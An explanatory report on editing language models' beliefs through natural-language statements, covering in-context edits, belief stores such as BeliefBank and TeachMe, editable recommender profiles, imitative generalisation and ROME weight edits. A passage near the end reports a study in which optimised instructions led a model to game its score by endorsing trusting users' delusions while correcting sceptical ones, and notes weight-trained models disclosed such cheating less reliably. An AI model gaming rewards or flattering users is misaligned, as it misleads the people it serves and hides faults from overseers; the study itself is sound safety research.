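# Editing a language model's beliefs through natural-language statements, and whether this makes them scrutable

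## What counts as a belief, an edit and scrutability

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. To predict text well, a language model has to learn a lot about the world, such as where cities are, how drugs interact and who won which war. Some of what it learns is wrong or goes out of date. People can try to correct it with ordinary sentences, either by including the right statement in the model's input or by training the model on text that treats the statement as true. Researchers do the same with statements they know to be false, because a false statement makes it easier to see what the edit changed.

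Editing a model's beliefs through natural-language statements is appealing because anyone can read a sentence. If a person could look up what a model takes to be true, change one line and know what would follow, models would be far easier to inspect and correct than most products of machine learning. The worry is that people could read the sentence without being able to tell what else the edit changed. An edit might leave the model with alien beliefs, meaning a largely coherent set of beliefs that no person holds, intended or foresaw.

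### The parts of a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the phrase "New Orleans is in" to explain how language models work. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next word and "aardvark" a low one. To calculate these probabilities, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of calculations called layers. To write, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

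The prompt is the text that the model takes in, including the user's message and any instructions a company has placed before it. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers produce while processing a prompt, and they are different for every text. Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer calculates, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, developers give the model the start of a passage, compare its prediction with what came next, and adjust the weights to make the real continuation slightly more likely. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text, or on people's ratings of the model's answers.

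An edit is a deliberate change meant to make a model treat a given statement as true. An in-context edit places the statement in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only while the statement remains in the context. A direct weight edit makes a small, calculated change to chosen weights so that the model recalls one fact differently. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on many machine-written documents that treat the statement as true.

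### Belief as consistent conduct

In this report, a model believes a claim if it consistently acts and answers as if the claim were true. This working definition leaves open whether models have minds.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several ways to predict what a thing will do in *True Believers* (1981). One can use its physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. One can use its design, as people do when they predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When neither is practical, one can take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, one might predict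 that a chess computer will not take a knight, because it knows that it would lose its rook. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer, and that no further fact is needed. He counted even a thermostat as a believer in a modest sense.

Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet on whether rabbits are birds. He thought it would take a bit of a story to explain how the man could really have believed that they are, because false beliefs depend on a background of true ones. Someone who sincerely believed that rabbits are birds would presumably also have odd views about feathers or eggs. So an edit that only makes a model repeat one false sentence on request has not yet given it the belief, which would also require changes to related beliefs.

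Dennett also warned against picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head. Language forces people to state their beliefs more precisely than they may hold them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who believes that he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, an editing statement may be more precise than whatever it changes in the model.

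Some philosophers think this notion of belief requires too little. The AI researcher Peter Hase, whom Filan interviewed in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, has argued with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and others that beliefs must aim at truth. Snow with wolf tracks in it carries information about a wolf without knowing anything. Filan answered that the snow doesn't use its information, and that a state which combines with goals to produce behaviour may be all an investigator needs. Hase acknowledged the tension, but held that behaviour is easier to predict when a system's beliefs track the truth and stay separate from its desires. Filan's less demanding notion is enough to start with when predicting what an edit will do.

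It also has the advantage that one can test it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models the records of 500 patients and put sixteen separate questions about each. How likely is kidney disease, as a number? Would you order a test? Would you order one if a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm? Would you take a bet at two to one? From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and from z they predicted the remaining answers. For yes-or-no choices they used a deliberately simple rule:

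logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

Here logit means the logarithm of the odds, α and β are constants fitted to each question, and a positive β means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. One number could not account for a model's answers if they had no common source. The same procedure was also run on a party game of hidden roles and on forecasts of social science experiments.

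For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Small models did much worse, and they often required more certainty when the choice was presented as a bet. So "belief" is a good description of strong models but not of weak ones, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown. None of these beliefs had been edited.

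### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Researchers can look for a language model's beliefs in its behaviour or in its activations. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein preferred activations. They thought a model's behaviour provided too little evidence, since a model that is offered a bet cannot be paid. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this view is too pessimistic, but the case for examining activations does not depend on it. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal pattern should meet before anyone calls it belief-like.

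The first condition is accuracy, which means that the pattern should mostly mark true things as true on questions where the model has had every chance to learn the answer. A fair test could ask where Paris is, but not whether humans have free will. Accuracy matters because beliefs should help to explain why the model does so well, but accuracy alone can mislead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had found something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

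Editors often implant a falsehood on purpose. One falsehood among thousands of truths does not violate the accuracy condition, because the condition applies to a model's beliefs in general. Herrmann and Levinstein mention a harder case in a footnote, in which a model trained on specially made synthetic text might form beliefs that are not accurate at all. It could then make more sense to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given that text.

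Coherence requires the pattern to respect logic and meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones. This requirement is also weak on its own, since "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy much the same checks as "this is true". A thoroughly alien set of beliefs could also pass.

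Uniformity means that one method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, for plants as well as for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is for the investigator's benefit, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no one could decode. They cite mildly discouraging evidence from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

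The use condition, which is the closest to Dennett's view, requires the model to draw on the pattern when it produces its output. Suppose an experimenter pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and then asks the model what to carry in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the pattern contributes to its answer.

### When a model plays a part

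Consistent conduct is harder to use as a test of belief for a language model than for a person, because models play characters so readily. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) points out that a model will state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, when playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. When playing Darwin in 1882, it denies knowing anything about DNA. The model's conduct is consistent within each conversation, and the intentional stance predicts its next answer as Aristotle just as well as its next answer as the ordinary assistant.

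Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey what might hold a language model's beliefs: the model as a set of weights, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona that training and prompts repeatedly produce. Several philosophers reject the set of weights because the model's behaviour varies so much from one context to another. Beckmann and Butlin favour the model in a single conversation and two views based on personas, but do not choose among these three.

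The problem is practical as well as philosophical. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this under normal questioning. Asking it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and in a standard test of lying, the model nearly always dropped its assigned character once a user said it could stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues conclude that one prompt may change what the model believes while a similar one only gets it to play a role.

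A model's stated probabilities vary even without characters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which line of reasoning they had happened to write before answering.

The definition still works if we specify the range of situations in which a claim guides the model's behavior. A claim that does so across many conversations, including those where nobody raised it or asked the model to play a character, is a belief of the model. A claim that does so only under one prompt is a belief within that conversation, which is the most an in-context edit can produce. Changes to the weights are meant to produce beliefs of the model, but they may fail. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned a model on 300 answers in the voice of each historical figure. The model adopted the figure's identity in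 98 percent of its answers, but its internal representation of the figure's false beliefs barely shifted towards true.

### What scrutability asks for

The word "scrutability" comes from research on software that adapts to its user. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) imagines a reader named Jane whose electronic newspaper selects stories to suit her. The newspaper keeps a user model, a record of her presumed interests. If Jane wonders why she is getting news of a children's film, she should be able to find the entry responsible and trace it to its source, perhaps her own ratings of animal films. Kay's main reason for wanting this was that people should be able to feel in control. The later paper *Scrutability of Intelligent Personal Assistants* describes scrutability as the user's ability "to actively study and modify the models".

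Most recommenders represent a person as a long list of numbers that would mean nothing to her. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the numbers with a paragraph of plain language, "short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly". In the paper's example, a system infers from a viewer's film ratings that he dislikes romantic comedies. He corrects the profile to say that he dislikes drunken antics but enjoys more refined romantic comedies. The system then removes *The Waterboy* from his recommendations and adds *Roman Holiday*.

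Their argument also requires the recommender to work only from the paragraph. An earlier system by Balog, Radlinski and a colleague showed users readable sentences about their tastes, but it chose films using numerical weights that the sentences left out, so users were reading only a summary of what determined their recommendations. The profile's length also matters, because a longer one captures more but fewer people will check it.

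Scrutability requires more than transparency, in the thin sense of being able to look, or controllability, the power to change something. A company that publishes its model's weights lets everybody look, but hardly anyone can tell from them what the model believes. A thumbs-down button changes the recommendations without showing why they came up. Scrutability requires both powers over the same thing, so that a person can change what she reads and the change does what her reading led her to expect. Radlinski and colleagues therefore proposed measuring scrutability by how well an edit achieves the outcome the user wanted.

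A language model has no such paragraph inside it. The editor's statement goes in, and what comes out is a different set of activations or weights. Carrying the standard over to that case gives three tests:

1. Reading before: can a person read the relevant belief before the edit?
2. Foresight: does the edit have the effects that its author foresaw, without others that matter?
3. Reading after: can a person read the resulting beliefs once the edit is done?

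If a plain-language profile really is a recommender's only source, the corrected profile shows what the system holds after an edit. A language model's beliefs have to be read again after an edit. The easiest way is to ask the model, and opinion on that method has shifted. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a model's answers about its beliefs probably don't draw on those beliefs and are instead whatever its training favors. Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. That is good evidence for asking when the model has no incentive to mislead, though asking covers only the questions someone thinks of.

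An edit to an email spam filter can pass one of these tests and fail others. Suppose a man finds that messages from his dentist have been going to the junk folder. He marks one "not junk", expecting the rest to reach his inbox, and they do. The edit passes the test of foresight because it had every effect he had in mind. Yet he could not have read beforehand that the filter classed the dentist's messages as junk, and he found out only when he missed an appointment. Nor can he read what the filter has learned from his correction. It may now let through messages from the dentist's address, messages containing the word "appointment", or everything sent through the same bulk mailing service. He will find out which when the next fraudulent appointment reminder arrives, and until then he will have no sign that the edit did anything he didn't intend.

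## Editing text that the model reads

When a spam filter stores a user's correction as numbers, the user can't read what the filter learned. If a language model sorted the mail instead, and read a page of plain rules before each message, the user could add "messages from my dentist are not junk", check the rule at any time and delete it if it caused trouble. An in-context edit like this stays readable because it is stored as text. However, how the model applies it still depends on weights that the user can't read.

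### How an in-context edit works

To update a model that finished training before the iPhone 17 came out, an editor writes "the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17" into a store that may already hold thousands of statements. When a question arrives, a search program finds the stored statements that most resemble it, either by comparing words or by turning each text into a list of numbers and finding the nearest lists. The system pastes these statements into the prompt before the question. The model then predicts an answer from the whole prompt, but its weights still favour an older phone, so it may give the old answer despite the statement. If the search misses the statement, the model answers as though nobody had edited it.

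A model given only the new statement often still answers from its weights, so editors add examples. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the three usual kinds with Apple products. A copy example repeats the new fact, that the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17, in the words of the question. An update example rephrases it, perhaps as the latest iPhone in the generation, so that the edit also works for other wordings. A retain example protects locality by stating a neighbouring fact that the edit should not change, such as which iPad is the newest.

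The prompt has limited room, and the examples in it have opposing effects. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing examples, using a small open model (Llama-3.2-3B) and a standard collection of invented facts called CounterFact. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and a neighbouring fact as retained if its old answer kept the higher probability.

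| What goes into the prompt | Edit succeeds | Works when reworded | Neighbour retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory text only (FactPrompt) | 55% | 26% | 34% |
| Fixed mix of examples (IKE) | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Examples chosen for edit success (DR-IKE) | 85% | 77% | 35% |
| Examples chosen for all three goals (MO-IKE) | 92% | 79% | 58% |

DR-IKE uses a small program that learns by trial and error which examples to include, and rewards it only for successful edits. The program learned to leave out the retain examples. Edits succeeded more often than with the fixed mix, but the model's answers about neighbouring facts changed far more often. MO-IKE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also penalises the program when an edit fails on a reworded question or changes the answer about a neighbouring fact. It did best on all three measures, but the model still gave the edited answer for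 42 percent of the neighbouring facts. On a second collection of questions, MO-IKE retained only 22 percent of the neighbouring facts.

So someone who adds one true sentence about phones may alter a model's answers about tablets, even though no weight has changed. The editor can undo the damage by deleting the sentence, but must first notice the damage. Models that are better at using the added statements seem to do much less damage. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trained three somewhat larger models to break a question into written steps and apply the retrieved statement where it belongs before answering. With 20,000 to 30,000 facts in the store, these models answered correctly on 89 percent of reworded questions and 93 percent of neighbouring ones. The facts remained readable text, but the models learned to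 apply them through further training, which changed their weights.

### Stores of stated beliefs

In-context editing puts only the corrections in writing, so a person who wants to read a belief before changing it also needs a written record of the model's existing beliefs. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built such a record by asking a model thousands of yes-or-no questions and storing the answers.

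Each entry in BeliefBank has a sentence, a verdict of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. For example, one entry marks "a poodle is a dog" as true, with weight 0.9. BeliefBank also has weighted rules, such as that dogs have tails. The model's raw answers often break these rules, so a program called a constraint solver chooses which answers to reverse, minimizing the combined weight of the reversed answers and the rules still broken. A tuning constant sets how much the answers count relative to the rules, and it is 1 in the example below.

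Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.9), whether it is a fish (0.6) and whether it has gills (0.7). Two rules with weight 1.0 state that no bird is a fish and no fish is a bird. A third, with weight 0.8, states that fish have gills.

| Bird? | Fish? | Gills? | What the solver pays for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | two broken rules | 2.0 |
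| yes | no | yes | reversing "fish" | 0.6 |
| no | yes | yes | reversing "bird" | 0.9 |
| yes | no | no | reversing "fish" and "gills" | 1.3 |

The other four combinations carry a penalty of 1.5 or more, so the solver marks "a swallow is a fish" as false. Kassner and colleagues define consistency as one minus the share of applicable rules that the beliefs violate. The consistency of the store has risen from one third to one, although the store still includes the false belief that a swallow has gills. A second mechanism addresses such errors by adding "a swallow is not a fish" to the prompt and asking about gills again. In Kassner and colleagues' example, the model then correctly answers no.

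The same calculation can make the model's beliefs consistent but false. If the model had been only 0.5 confident that a swallow is a bird, the calculation would have favored the belief that it is a fish, and the result would not have violated any rule.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules drawn from existing databases of concepts, and both consistency and accuracy improved. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes REFLEX, a later system that builds a graph of beliefs and rules for each question and applies the same kind of solver. With REFLEX, consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, to about 96 percent, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. REFLEX does let a user see which beliefs led to an answer and, where the solver has overruled the model, which other beliefs led it to do so.

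*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system in which the user makes the corrections, rather than a solver as in BeliefBank. TeachMe supports each answer with a short chain of statements. It asks the model whether each statement is true and discards the chain if the model answers no to any of them. A statement counts as a belief if the model says "yes" to it once, which is a weaker standard than requiring the model to act consistently with it.

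In one TeachMe example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is magnetic metal. The user objects that pennies are copper. TeachMe still answers yes, now because magnets attract copper. When the user rejects that too, TeachMe changes its answer and stores both corrections in its memory. When the user later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the correction about copper and answers correctly. The first correction exposed a second false belief that nobody had asked about, which is a good argument for showing people the reasons along with the answer.

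When a simulated teacher corrected TeachMe on a quarter of the training questions, it scored within 1 percent of what it reached with corrections on all of them. Corrections from real users raised its performance on unseen questions by more than 15 percent. Those questions covered the same topics as the ones it had been taught on, so the result is little evidence of how corrections affect performance on other topics.

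Even here, the model can override a user's correction. TeachMe retrieves up to five stored corrections and places them in the prompt, which in the paper's words "encourages (but does not force)" the model to use them. The system also makes the model try a chain of reasoning that starts with each correction, but these chains go through the same check as any others, and the model can reject them.

### Editing a written profile

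The effect of an edit is easier to measure in a recommender, because each edited profile yields a new list to compare with the old one. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built a system of the kind Radlinski and colleagues had proposed. For films, one model describes each trailer in words, and another condenses the descriptions of everything a person has watched into a profile. The recommender uses that profile to rank films. The two models are not given titles, so they can't draw on information they already have about a particular film.

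Öncel and colleagues had a language model edit the profiles, adding or removing one attribute at a time, such as a film genre or the colour of a garment. They then counted how many of the top 20 recommendations had that attribute:

effect of an edit = share of the top 20 after the edit − share before it

The number should be negative after a removal and positive after an addition. Across 18 film genres and seven underlying recommenders, edits generally moved the lists in the right direction, though by very different amounts. Drama was hard to add or remove because about half of the 11,355 films carry that label and many also belong to other genres. The formula measures only the attribute that the editor meant to change, so it wouldn't show whether removing horror also removed thrillers.

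Recommenders that use profiles people can read are less accurate than ordinary ones, and the gap depends on the subject. On a standard score for how highly a system ranks the items a person went on to choose, the readable versions did 3 to 6 percent worse on films and 9 to 32 percent worse on music. Perhaps people's taste in songs is harder to put into words than their taste in films, or perhaps the descriptions of the audio were worse.

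Öncel and colleagues rewrote profiles so that "enjoys horror" became "dislikes horror". The edit is clear to any reader, but it did not reliably reduce the number of horror films that the standard system recommended. That system had been trained on profiles that mentioned only likes, so it had not learned how "dislikes" should affect its recommendations. The edit worked reliably only after they trained a version on profiles that included dislikes.

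### Putting everything into the text

A profile covers one person's tastes, and a store like TeachMe's holds a few hundred corrections. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much more ambitious approach, now known as imitative generalisation. It would write everything a system learns from its data into a text, called z, chosen according to what people find plausible.

Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, D, every husky is on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", a rule that fits D perfectly but fails on the second set. Even a person who didn't know what a husky looks like would think this rule absurd and would prefer one about large, fluffy dogs that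 resemble wolves.

To make use of that preference, people first judge how plausible they find various candidate texts. They also judge how likely each label is for a photograph, assuming that a given text is true. Nobody could supply enough of these judgements for a full search, so models learn to imitate them. The search then looks for the text with the highest total score:

z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

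Here P(z) is the probability that people assign to the text z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that they would give the correct label y for photograph x if they took z as true, and the sum runs over all the photographs in D. People then use the chosen text, z*, to label a sample of the second set, and a final model learns to imitate their labels. Those labels already reflect people's judgment of how a lesson about snow applies to grass, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate from one to the other.

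Suppose people give the wolf-like description a probability of one in a hundred and the pixel rule one in a million. If both predict the labels equally well, the description scores higher by the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2 points. If the pixel rule instead made the correct label 1 percent more probable on each of 1,000 photographs, it would gain about 10 points and win. People's judgement of what is plausible therefore decides between texts that predict almost equally well, but a strange text can still beat a sensible one if it predicts slightly better on each of many examples.

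If the scheme worked, it would come close to passing all three tests of scrutability. People could read z, change a line, use the text themselves to work out what followed, and then read the result. Barnes calls it more a research proposal than an algorithm. A similar method exists on a much smaller scale, where a rule for a number puzzle fits in a sentence. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) had a language model suggest rules in plain English for puzzles about numbers and sets. The system then weighed each rule by its fit to the examples and by a prior estimated from human data, and it could predict people's judgements.

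#### A text too long to read

Barnes acknowledges that a z containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and that searching through long texts is hard. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. She imagines a blind person trying to label the photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find the edges of a dog pixel by pixel. It is even less clear what a readable account of protein folding would look like.

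One reply is that nobody needs to read all of z. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants that take on parts of it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, quoting only the passages that matter. Either method could bring the relevant passages of an enormous text to a person's attention. But, as Barnes notes, this requires an aligned model that can read z and pull out the right parts. How readable the text is then depends on how far people can trust that model.

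Barnes also considers replacing most of the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this unit detects dog ears". The labels would then have to be right. A unit that detects snow would perform just as well on D if it were labelled "husky detector", so people would have to catch the error by noticing that ears and fur didn't affect the unit.

#### Sentences that depend on one another

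A second difficulty would remain even if people could read every sentence. The objective depends on the probability of the whole text, but people can judge only a few sentences at a time. Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022), in *Learning the smooth prior*, consider four near-identical sentences about huskies looking like wolves, plus one about tomatoes being red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky sentences are almost certainly either all true or all false, so the probability that all five sentences are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Treating them as five independent claims would give 0.59. In a text with millions of sentences, each overlapping with many others to some degree, such errors could overwhelm the prior.

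Shah replied that a debate could find the error. If one debater puts the probability of z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴, they split the text in two, find the half on which they disagree, and repeat this until they reach a single sentence. Irving answered that this works only if the probability of the whole text can be recovered from judgements about a few sentences at a time.

Checking pairs of statements is not enough in general, as two tosses of a fair coin show. Consider two lists of three statements. Both contain "the first toss is heads" and "the second toss is heads", but the first list ends with "the tosses match" and the second with "the tosses differ". In both lists, each statement has a probability of one half and each pair has a probability of one quarter. All three statements in the first list can be true together, with probability one quarter, but those in the second list can't.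 A judge who looked only at pairs therefore could not tell a possible set of beliefs from an impossible one. Irving hoped that some weaker assumption would hold well enough in practice, but he did not know how to state it.

He also gave a hypothetical example of such a fault in use. On one economic view, stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system might recommend the first policy in one conversation and the second in another, and each answer would look reasonable to the person who read it. Hubinger suggested letting a debater cite what its opponent would have said on other questions. That would catch this contradiction, but not one spread across too many statements to summarize on a page.

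Irving thought z would probably just be the weights of a network that produces statements only when someone asks for them. That would lose most of what made the text attractive.

### What the words leave to the weights

On a smaller scale, Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, kept what a system learns in readable text. They had one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to raise the second model's score, without changing its weights, and they deliberately made the scoring easy to cheat. In one of three settings, the model earned more by agreeing with the delusions of trusting users while correcting sceptical ones. The resulting instructions described the whole scheme, including how to tell the two kinds of user apart. Across the three settings, instructions that led to frequent cheating described it in a clear majority of cases.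 Models that had learned to cheat through changes to their weights mentioned it less reliably in their written reasoning. Deleting the lines about cheating from the instructions reduced the cheating and improved performance on the real task.

This is good evidence that text makes bad lessons easier to find and remove. Biddulph and colleagues also found two ways that readable text can mislead. In an early version of a word game, the model already tended to skip the self-criticism that would have lowered its score, so the instructions didn't need to mention the trick. And when they deleted the main description of a cheat, harmless-looking remnants sometimes still produced a milder form of it. Also, in two of the three settings, no set of instructions scored as high as training the weights.

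Models can do worse on questions when given a text that lacks the answers than when given no text. In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) revised English Wikipedia articles using facts from other languages' editions. Their system lists each new claim for a reviewer, flags any that contradict the article, and shows changes in wording separately. They gave seven models questions based on the other editions. The models averaged 37 percent with no article, 30 percent with the original English article, and 69 percent with the revised one. On questions that the original article covered, the revision lowered their average from 92 to 88 percent, although it kept about 95 percent of the old claims.

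A readable edit lets people check exactly what they have told the model and take it back. If the system shows its reasons, they can also see some of the beliefs that the model combines with their statement. They cannot tell from the text how broadly the model will apply the statement, whether it will override it, or what it will assume about matters the statement does not cover. To find out, they have to test the model's answers, including answers on subjects the statement never mentions. Even if a belief holds up in those tests, the model may still abandon it when a user argues against it.

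## Rewriting one fact in the weights

Changing a model's answers without putting the new statement in the prompt requires changing its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this for single facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their best-known example, they adjusted a small part of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica, which was not in the edit.

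Researchers could already change a fact by training the model further, or by using a second network to predict the right weight change. Meng and colleagues instead calculated the change from a hypothesis about how the model recalls facts, and called their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The project's web page, Bau Lab's *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, distinguished knowing a fact from merely saying it, because knowledge carries over to new contexts. ROME only partly met that standard. Its successors have fixed some of its faults, and most still rely on its arithmetic.

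### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which parts matter for recalling a fact. This procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

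1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded activation. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

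They repeated the third run for every token and layer. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs at that token mattered far more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when it processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

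### Calculating the edit

An MLP contains two matrices. The first helps turn the activations at a position into a list of numbers k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another list, the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activations it passes on. If the key represents the Eiffel Tower, the value represents what the model associates with it, including Paris. On this view, W is a memory that stores many key-value pairs.

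ROME first finds the key for the subject, k\*, by averaging the keys that the model produces for "the Eiffel Tower" when the phrase follows each of 50 short random texts. It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Rome". The search penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

The last step is to replace W with a matrix Ŵ = W + Δ that returns v\* for the key k\*. This requires Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*, and many matrices Δ would do. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the rest of the memory. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia. The best Δ makes the total squared change to the ordinary outputs, ‖ΔK‖², as small as possible. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a column of numbers) gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, and the requirement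 on k\* then fixes Λ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change is a single column multiplied by a single row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which explains the method's name.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of invented facts, to test ROME. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model favoured the invented answer over the true one almost every time, and for 96 percent of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects, it favoured the true answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. Ordinary finetuning on the new fact reached 88 percent on reworded prompts but only 40 percent on neighbouring subjects. In one example, an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then described him as a physician in response to several differently worded prompts, and its description of another physicist,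 Robert Millikan, stayed the same.

### How the change spreads

The formula also gives the effect of an edit on every other key. For a key q, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀq, which is the same correction Λ scaled by how much q overlaps with the edited key k\*.

In a simple example, the memory's keys have only two numbers each. W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and C is also the identity, so it has no effect. The edited key k\* is (1,0) and its new value v\* is (0,1). The correction v\* − Wk\* is then (−1,1), and Ŵ has the rows (0,0) and (1,1).

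| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited key | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,1), at right angles to it | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1), which overlaps with it | (1,1) | (0,2) |

The edited key and the key at right angles to it behave as intended, but the output for (1,1) also changes by the full correction. The calculation is the same whether (1,1) represents another name for the Eiffel Tower, which should move to Rome too, or Notre-Dame, which should stay in Paris. How the edit spreads depends on the geometry of the keys, so it matches the meaning of the statement only where the geometry does.

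Putting C back helps, but it can move the side effect to a different key. Suppose ordinary text produces the keys (1,1) and (1,0) equally often and never produces (0,1). C then has the rows (2,1) and (1,1), and the formula gives a Ŵ that swaps the two numbers in any key. The edit still works, and (1,1) now keeps its original output. But (0,1), whose output the first version didn't change, now returns (1,0). A check on the same sample of text would miss this because the sample doesn't include (0,1).

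Real keys have thousands of numbers, so such collisions are easier to avoid. Still, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations among a model's internal representations, which may not match the way people group facts.

### Is the tower really in Rome?

In *But is it really in Rome*, Thibodeau tested ROME, mostly on GPT-2, and found that the edit depended on the words "Eiffel Tower". The model wrote as if the tower were in Rome when the prompt included those words. When a prompt about Rome left them out, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as it would have before the edit. When asked about Paris, it still put the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that their edits work only in one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately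 from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Edits failed in the same way when the prompt described a person instead of naming them. Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, and the model said French whenever the prompt contained his name, but not when it referred to him as the founder of Amazon. He also changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered French when he identified her by one of her films.

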